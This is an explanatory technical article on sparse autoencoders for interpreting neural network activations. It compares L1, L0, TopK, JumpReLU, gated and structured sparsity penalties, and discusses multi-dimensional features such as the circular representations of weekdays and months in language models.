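# Structured sparsity penalties for interpretable neural network activations

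## What are activations, features and sparse autoencoders?

Structured sparsity penalties constrain which entries of a vector may be nonzero together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained neural networks compute, have begun to apply these penalties to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero number represents something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

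### Activations and neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one position of the input. A position is a token (a word or part of a word) in a language model and a patch of the image in many vision models. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, the language model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and an activation of 4,096 numbers at each. Each layer therefore represents a token as a point in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

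A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. As an indication of how common the problem is, the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites short explanations that GPT-4 wrote for some 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent, though this figure also depends on GPT-4's skill at explaining neurons.

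In some parts of a network, there is little reason to look at single coordinates. Transformer language models, for example, keep a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible matrix to such a representation and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically even though the coordinates would be entirely different.

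### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues found no definition that fully satisfied them. They treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. In their account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Some features seem to need several dimensions instead of one direction, which is much of the motivation for structured penalties.

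The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small and a nonlinear function can filter most of it out.

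Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

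*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) has since proved when recovery is possible in a similar toy model, where *n* features are each either on or off. If the feature directions are suitably spread out, one matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU identify the active features with high probability, as long as their expected number is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. Guaranteeing recovery for every possible combination of active features is harder, and for the most evenly spread directions the guarantee extends to combinations of on the order of √*d* features. The result is encouraging for sparse autoencoders because their encoder has much the same form, although an autoencoder must also find the directions.

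### From dictionary learning to the sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning is the older, general version of the task. Given a large collection of vectors, it looks for a set of directions, called atoms, such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The set of atoms is the dictionary. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many weightings can produce the same vector, and requiring few nonzero weights makes the problem solvable. Finding the sparsest weighting exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

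A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single pass through a small network. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to classical methods partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot read from its activations.

For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes a code $z$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually many times larger than $d$:

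$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc})$$

Each entry of the code is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $d_i$, column *i* of the decoder matrix, is the atom that belongs to latent *i*, and $b$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise, on average over many activations, the loss

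$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. Researchers work out what a latent means only after training, usually by reading the inputs on which it is largest.

An autoencoder could bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction by making every latent tiny and every atom correspondingly long. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each atom at 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each latent by the length of its atom inside the penalty.

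### A reconstruction with numbers

The symbols in the loss denote norms, which measure the size of a vector in different ways. L0 is the number of nonzero entries (it is called a norm, though it is not strictly one). L1 is the sum of the absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squares. The support of a code is the set of its nonzero latents, so L0 is the size of the support.

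Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the role of sparsity with three atoms in two dimensions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and $d_3 = (-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Without offsets, the code (1/3, 0, 0) rebuilds the activation (1/3, 0) exactly. So does the code (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the second and third atoms together cancel two thirds of the first.

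| Code | Support | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0) | {1} | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2.33 | 1.37 |

The two codes have the same reconstruction error, but the first has a lower L0 or L1 penalty. If we allow only codes with no negative entries and at most two nonzero entries, every activation in this plane has exactly one code.

The activation (1/2, √3/2) is the sum of the first two atoms. If the encoder simply computes the dot product of the activation with each atom, the results are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and ReLU turns them into the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but interference between the two atoms has halved their values. With λ = 0.1, the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, for a loss of 0.35. The exact code (1, 1, 0) has a loss of only 0.2, so training can lower the loss by changing the encoder. The loss is lowest,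 at 0.19, for the code (0.9, 0.9, 0), because the penalty is 0.02 lower than for the exact code and the squared error is only 0.01 higher. The L1 penalty therefore shrinks the values of latents that should be active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, list this shrinkage among their reasons for dropping L1. They used the TopK rule, which keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a penalty but apply it to L0. They give each latent a learned threshold below which it becomes zero (the JumpReLU function), so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.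 Most small changes to a threshold leave L0 unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and they substitute an approximate one.

All these rules limit the size of the code or of its support, without accounting for which latents belong together. Structured sparsity also penalizes some supports more than others of the same size, so a code using latents 1 and 2 can receive a smaller penalty than one using latents 1 and 3.

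### Penalties on codes, on activations and on weights

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train after the large network has finished training, without changing the large network. The sparsity penalty applies to the SAE's code. A different approach is to penalise the large network's own activations during its training, in the hope that its neurons will be interpretable.

Bricken and colleagues tried the latter and abandoned it. They even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that one on-off neuron must help predict the next token, and that four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty in a quarter of cases and must split its probability among three tokens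 in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. An SAE is trained on squared reconstruction error, which does not necessarily reward polysemantic neurons in the same way.

A penalty that drives weights to zero removes connections permanently, because weights are the same for every input once training ends, whereas a sparsity penalty on activations allows a different small set of latents to be active for each token. Much of the engineering literature uses "structured sparsity" to mean removing whole rows or channels of weights to make a network smaller and faster.

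### Origins and present scale

The method began in the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse dictionary from patches of natural photographs. Its atoms were small oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace sparse autoencoders themselves to work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on images. In 2023, papers by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues extended the method to language models. Bricken and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents to 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

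A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on activations from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. But about 65 percent of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and only 7 percent were dead. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, so the reconstructions still lacked much of what the network uses.

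Public releases since then have grown more in coverage than in width. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents and a K of 50 or 100, which multiplies out to 544 autoencoders across layers and settings. He and colleagues used 14 GPUs and codes of 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Sparse codes of this size still lose information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a released 16,000-latent autoencoder for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B left 22.6 percent of the variance unexplained with about 38 active latents per token, and another left 18.6 percent with about 76.

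Some researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which classifiers that read SAE latents did no better than classifiers that read the activations directly. They argue that SAEs remain useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, a job poorly suited to ordinary classifiers because they need the concept in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools even as it released its largest set of them.

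## What do norm penalties control, and what do they leave free?

L0 and L1 penalties are separable, which means each is a sum of terms that depend on one latent each. They can make a latent fire less often or less strongly, but the penalty on each latent does not depend on which others fire with it. Most refinements of the sparse autoencoder's penalty since 2023 are still separable, because they were designed to fix other problems, such as L1 shrinking the latents' values.

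### Separable penalties

For a code $z$ with $m$ latents, a separable penalty has the form

$$P(z) = \phi_1(z_1) + \phi_2(z_2) + \dots + \phi_m(z_m)$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a function of a single number. For L1 this function is the absolute value, and for the squared L2 norm it is the square. For L0 it equals 1 if the latent is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the average penalty over *N* activations, and we can do the two sums in either order:

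$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(z^{(n)}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_i(z_i^{(n)})\right]$$

The bracket for latent *i* contains only the values of latent *i*. If we put the codes in a table, with a row for each activation and a column for each latent, we can shuffle each column separately without changing the average penalty, even though the shuffle destroys all information about which latents fire together.

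Here are three sets of codes for four activations, using four latents:

| | Codes A | Codes B | Codes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | (1,1,0,0) twice, (0,0,1,1) twice | (1,0,1,0), (1,0,0,1), (0,1,1,0), (0,1,0,1) | (1,1,1,1) twice, (0,0,0,0) twice |
| How often each latent is on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average L0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average L1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared L2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average L2 | √2 | √2 | 1 |
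| Latents 1 and 2 both on | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Latents 1 and 3 both on | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In codes A, latents 1 and 2 always fire together. In codes B they never do, and latent 1 fires with latent 3 exactly as often as it would by chance. No separable penalty can distinguish the three sets, even if it weights the latents differently.

The unsquared L2 norm is not separable, because the square root applies to the whole sum. Its average is lower for codes C than for the other two. TopK is not separable either, since whether a latent is kept depends on the values of all the others. With K = 2, it rules out codes C, which have four active latents on half of the inputs.

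But neither the L2 norm nor TopK distinguishes A from B. Both depend on the values in a code, regardless of which latents hold them, so rearranging the values within a single code does not change its L2 norm or its number of active latents. For example, swapping latents 2 and 3 turns (1,1,0,0) into (1,0,1,0), and similar swaps turn the other codes in A into the other codes in B.

Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, raised this objection to L1 in regression, where the vector's entries are the weights of input variables. In their example, neuroscientists expect the voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) that reveal a brain state to lie close together, but L1 ignores their positions. L1 allows any support. If we instead divide the variables into groups and penalise the L2 norm of each group, the possible supports are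 generally unions of whole groups. This penalty does give codes A and B different values.

### What the reconstruction term adds

The argument so far concerns only the penalty, not the whole training objective. With a fixed decoder, codes A and B generally reconstruct different activations, so the reconstruction error determines which fits the data. The decoder also changes during training, and this affects which latents fire together.

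Suppose the four atoms are perpendicular and of length 1, and the data are the activations reconstructed from codes A. Every activation is then either $d_1 + d_2$ or $d_3 + d_4$. A decoder with the atom $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct $d_1 + d_2$ with a single latent of value $\sqrt{2}$. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to about 1.41, with no loss of accuracy. So the objective as a whole favours merging latents 1 and 2 because they always fire together.

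Unfortunately, the penalty also favours merging for codes B. These codes could describe objects that are either red or blue (latents 1 and 2) and either round or square (latents 3 and 4). Four merged atoms, one for each combination of colour and shape, also lower L0 to 1 and L1 to 1.41. The autoencoder would then have a latent for red round objects but none for red objects in general. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with K = 1. It can rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own atom, but they call the code "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

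The reconstruction term therefore creates relations between latents, but these may not match the relations between features. A penalty that depended on the pairing could discourage the merging in one case but not the other.

### Why L1 shrinks latents

Take a single latent whose atom has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other active atoms. Let $x$ be the dot product of the activation (after subtracting the offset) with the atom, and suppose that $x$ is positive. The best value $w$ for the latent minimises

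$$(x - w)^2 + \lambda w, \qquad w \ge 0$$

The derivative is $-2(x - w) + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is below λ/2, this value is negative. The loss then rises as soon as $w$ leaves zero, so the best choice is zero. The solution is

$$w = \max(x - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

This operation is called soft-thresholding. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) derives it for a loss with half the squared error, which makes the threshold λ instead of λ/2. L1 sets small latents to zero, as intended, but it also subtracts the same amount from every latent that remains.

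With an L0 penalty, keeping the latent removes an error of $x^2$ and adds a penalty of λ, so it is best to keep the latent at its full value if $x$ exceeds √λ and set it to zero otherwise (hard-thresholding). A squared L2 penalty divides every latent by 1 + λ and sets none to zero, so it does not produce sparse codes. The next table compares these penalties with one that uses the square root of the latent. For L0, L1 and the square root, we choose λ so that the threshold is 0.25.

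| Penalty on the latent | λ | x = 0.2 | x = 0.4 | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Square root | 0.136 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 2.98 |
| L0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Squared L2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The square root is one penalty with an exponent below 1. As Bach and colleagues note, the sum of such terms approaches L0 as the exponent approaches zero. These penalties shrink large latents very little. However, they are not convex even when the decoder is fixed, so an optimiser can settle on a code that is better than its neighbours but not the best one. The slope of the square root also grows without limit near zero, which strongly pushes any latent that becomes small towards zero. L1 is convex for a fixed decoder and has a moderate slope everywhere, so it became the standard substitute for L0.

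When atoms are not perpendicular, the amount of shrinkage also depends on the decoder. In the earlier example with three atoms in a plane, λ was 0.1 and each of the two active latents shrank by 0.1, twice the λ/2 that the formula gives for a latent on its own. The two atoms partly cancel each other, so lowering both latents adds less reconstruction error than it would if the atoms were perpendicular. Although the penalty is separable, the value of each latent that minimises the whole loss depends on the other latents.

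### Rescaling, gates and thresholds

L1 also depends on the scale of the latents, so researchers either fix the length of the atoms or multiply each latent by the length of its atom inside the penalty. Neither method reduces shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *Jumping Ahead* that the multiplication also let them train the gated autoencoders described next without periodically resetting dead latents.

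The gated sparse autoencoder addresses shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues observed that the encoder does two things, detecting which latents should be active and estimating their values, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their encoder therefore computes a gate value and a magnitude value for each latent. The latent is active if its gate value is positive, and the magnitude value then determines how large it is. The two computations share directions in activation space but have their own scales and offsets. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate value.

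An on-off gate provides no gradient, so the loss includes a term that measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder can rebuild the activation from the gate values alone. Without this term, the loss would not train the gates to be useful.

In tests on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, shrinkage was measured by a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions are the right size on average and falls below 1 when they are too small. The ratio was about 1 for gated autoencoders. For ordinary ones it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty weight λ increased. Gated autoencoders also needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Rescaling an ordinary autoencoder's latents after training did not close this gap, so the advantage does not come from correcting the values alone. L1 had apparently also led the ordinary autoencoder to learn worse directions.

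The interpretability results were less clear. The authors and their colleagues rated 150 latents from the model Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B as 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable), without knowing which autoencoder each latent came from. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the authors concluded only that the two kinds were similarly interpretable.

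A gated autoencoder with shared directions is equivalent to one that uses JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own threshold. *Jumping Ahead* trains the thresholds directly with an L0 penalty. The loss on a single activation provides no useful gradient for the thresholds, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Training estimates this change from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold. It raises the threshold if keeping the latent on for those activations reduces the reconstruction error by less than the penalty λ.

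On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents and at several layers, JumpReLU autoencoders gave more faithful reconstructions than gated ones at any given L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK. JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents that fired on over 10 percent of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the total at this width. Each JumpReLU threshold still applies to a single latent, and the L0 penalty would be the same for codes A and codes B.

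### A fixed number of active latents

TopK needs no penalty, but its latents can stop activating, or "die". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an atom stops receiving a gradient when its latent is no longer among the K largest, so it may never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without precautions. They prevented most of these deaths by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that live latents missed.

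A fixed K also gives a full stop the same number of latents as a complicated technical term. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the *BK* largest values in a batch of *B* activations, so K is only the average number of latents per activation. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), this improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity, though the paper did not test interpretability directly. After training, a single threshold estimated from the training data replaces the selection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that otherwise the code of one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in every autoencoder it trains.

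BatchTopK is also closer than TopK to a separable penalty. With K = 2, BatchTopK allows a batch of four activations to have eight nonzero latents in total, so it permits codes C, which TopK rules out. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the same difference with Lagrange multipliers, which act as λ here by setting the penalty for one more active latent. TopK corresponds to a separate multiplier for each activation, while BatchTopK corresponds to one multiplier for the whole batch, much like an ordinary L0 penalty.

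At least one failure that researchers have associated with L1 can persist without it. In a toy model, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that absorption still occurred under BatchTopK. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction.

### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame L1 for dead latents as well as for shrinkage. If many atoms point in similar directions, a small change in the activation can produce an abrupt change in the code that minimises the L1 loss. They argue that an encoder with a single layer cannot reproduce such abrupt changes, and that some latents end up never firing. Their alternative adapts a method from regression, the elastic net, which combines L1 with the squared L2 norm:

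$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{i} w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is small when the running average of latent *i* is high relative to the most active latents, and large when it is low. Latents with strong and regular activity therefore shrink little, while weak ones receive a heavy penalty. This could eliminate latents before they have learned anything, so training begins with equal weights and introduces the differences gradually.

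The squared L2 term can make latents fire together, but only if their atoms are similar. Suppose two latents have the same atom and their values must add up to 1. The codes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same L1 norm, but their squared L2 norms are 1 and 0.5, so the elastic net penalty is lower when both latents are used. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping can make the elastic net's codes harder to interpret. The grouping arises from the decoder. The penalty itself is the same for codes A and B, because each latent has the same average, and therefore the same weight, in both.

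In synthetic data with 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions and 16 active at a time, the method left no latents dead when the atoms were uncorrelated, though it explained slightly less variance than the alternatives. When the atoms were strongly correlated, about 41 percent of its latents died, compared with over 95 percent for TopK at typical sparsity levels. Chaudhry and colleagues trained every method without the techniques for reviving dead latents that are standard in TopK training, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage over TopK as researchers normally use it.

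### Do Group Bias Adaptation's groups tie latents together?

Group Bias Adaptation divides the latents into groups, which makes it sound like a structured method. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* to control how often each latent fires without tuning λ or K. Each group has a target frequency, starting at about 0.1 and halving with each successive group. With ten groups, the targets would range from about 1 in 10 inputs to about 1 in 5,000. These targets are meant to accommodate both common features, such as "cat", and rare ones, such as "marmoset".

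The algorithm trains the weights on reconstruction error alone and adjusts the encoder's offsets separately, every 50 training steps:

- If a latent has fired more often than its group's target, the algorithm lowers its offset by a small fraction of the largest value that the latent reached before the ReLU.
- If a latent has fired on fewer than one in a million inputs, the algorithm raises its offset by a small fraction of the average of these largest values across the group.

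The members of a group share a target frequency and the size of the step that revives a dead latent. Neither rule depends on whether two members fire on the same input, so despite its name, the method does not impose structure on which latents fire together. If all four latents in our example had a target of 1/2, the algorithm would leave the offsets unchanged for both codes A and codes B, however we grouped the latents.

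Bias adaptation may still be a better way to train an unstructured code. Chen and colleagues prove that a version of it recovers all the true features if the data follow their statistical model and satisfy certain conditions. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they report a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as good as TopK's, and latents that are more consistent across training runs. Consistency matters because, as they note, earlier work found that TopK autoencoders learn noticeably different latents when started from different random weights.

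### Sparsity trained into the network

Researchers can also apply unstructured sparsity to the network's own neurons while it learns its task. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) kept only the *k* highest values in the hidden layer of a network trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and toys (NORB). Classifiers that used these representations were more accurate than those based on several alternatives of the time, including networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These comparisons did not test whether people could understand the neurons.

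In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to improve interpretability directly with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax share. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest number. For the inputs (3, 1, 0, 0), SoLU outputs about (2.4, 0.1, 0, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. In blinded comparisons, a larger fraction of neurons appeared to have a simple explanation than in ordinary transformers. But the network needed an additional normalisation step to perform as well as ordinary transformers, and they suspected that this step let it keep using features spread across many weakly active neurons.

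SoLU also treats all the neurons in a layer alike. Permuting its inputs permutes its outputs in the same way, so it encourages competition among the neurons without favouring any particular combination. A group penalty would not have made the neurons interpretable in Bricken and colleagues' models where only one neuron was active at a time, because there were no combinations of active neurons to constrain.

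## What goes wrong when related dimensions are penalised separately?

L0 and L1 penalties don't account for which latents fire together, and this matters more when a feature needs two or more dimensions, as some seem to. The autoencoder must then use several latents for one feature, the penalty counts each of them separately, and training can often lower the total by spreading the feature over many latents, which is called feature splitting. A related failure, absorption, affects even one-dimensional features if one of them implies another.

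### What makes a feature multi-dimensional?

We can always write two unrelated features side by side and call the result a two-dimensional feature, so a useful definition has to exclude mere combinations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift of these vectors splits them into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet either of two conditions:

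- The two parts are statistically independent, in which case the feature is separable. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place name.
- The vectors fall into two sets that do not overlap, and *b* is constant in one of them. The feature is then a mixture. Their example is a code with one entry for each breed of dog, where only one entry is nonzero at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Points spread evenly around a circle are a simple example. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, and the circle looks the same after any rotation, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line crosses a circle at most two points, so no line contains a sizeable share of the points.

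Real activations do not meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min\ I(a; b)$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line:

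$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

They set ε = 0.1, so the band extends on each side of the line to a tenth of the points' typical (root mean square) distance from it. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. They computed both scores only for two-dimensional projections, trying 1,000 rotation angles for the separability index and using gradient descent for the mixture index.

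The superposition hypothesis can be extended to multi-dimensional features by giving each feature its own low-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. An activation is still a sum of a few features. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of activation space, but in their construction the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If that construction is close to the best possible, there is a strong incentive to store each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

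### Circles for weekdays and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues sorted the atoms of sparse autoencoders into clusters with similar directions. They rebuilt activations from one cluster's latents at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first reflected how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

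The two scores gave some support to these finds. Out of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of both scores. But Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three clusters by eye, and they found no other clearly interpretable examples among the roughly 2,000 clusters they inspected in Mistral. They do not know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering method misses them.

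Another difficulty is that the strict definition of a mixture would include seven isolated points, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the days. It therefore matters whether the network also uses the space between the points. In Mistral, "winter" activates a region between December and January, and there is a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday. The activation for Monday moved towards Sunday when the text was "very early on Monday" and towards Tuesday when it was "very late on Monday".

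A circle in a plot may still play no part in the network's computation. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has both circles. They then intervened on the two larger models as follows:

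1. They took the activations at the word for the starting day or month and kept their five largest principal components.
2. They fitted a linear map from these components to a circle, so that day α of the week corresponds to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
3. They replaced the model's point on this circle with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.

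In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt with the other starting day. Two numbers were therefore nearly enough to specify the starting day. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle showed that the answer depended on the point's angle.

Because a map fitted to labelled days could find a circle that the autoencoder did not, they repeated the weekday test in the plane found by clustering. They subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a more negative result means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the result was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with a map fitted to the model's principal components. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted map had almost no effect (0.03).

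In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and colours as well as days. A manifold is their term for the curve or surface traced by a feature's values. As they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the network can use intermediate values, though only for a small set of concepts chosen because they vary continuously.

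### How many atoms does a feature need?

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. A nonnegative latent can reconstruct only points on the ray along its atom. We need 32 atoms to keep the error below 0.1 everywhere on the circle, and 315 to keep it below 0.01. If two latents may be active, the three atoms from the earlier triangle example reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

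Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Take a feature that spans *d* dimensions, with activations of length *t*, and let at most *k* atoms be active at once. If *k* is less than *d*, the number of atoms *N* needed to keep every error below ε satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

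for sufficiently small ε, where *C* does not depend on ε. The effect of demanding a tenth of the error depends strongly on *d* and *k*:

| Dimensions *d* | Active atoms *k* | Exponent | Growth of the bound when ε falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 4 | none | The bound no longer applies |

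The bound follows from comparing areas. Any *k* atoms span a subspace of at most *k* dimensions, and the part of the sphere within distance ε of that subspace has area at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most *kN^k* ways to choose up to *k* of the *N* atoms. The regions near the resulting subspaces must together cover the feature, so *N^k* must be at least of order (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the *k*-th root gives the bound.

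If latents can be negative, *d* perpendicular atoms can rebuild the feature without error once *k* reaches *d*, so splitting is unnecessary. With ReLU, the autoencoder needs at least one more atom, or an offset that shifts the feature so that no latent has to be negative.

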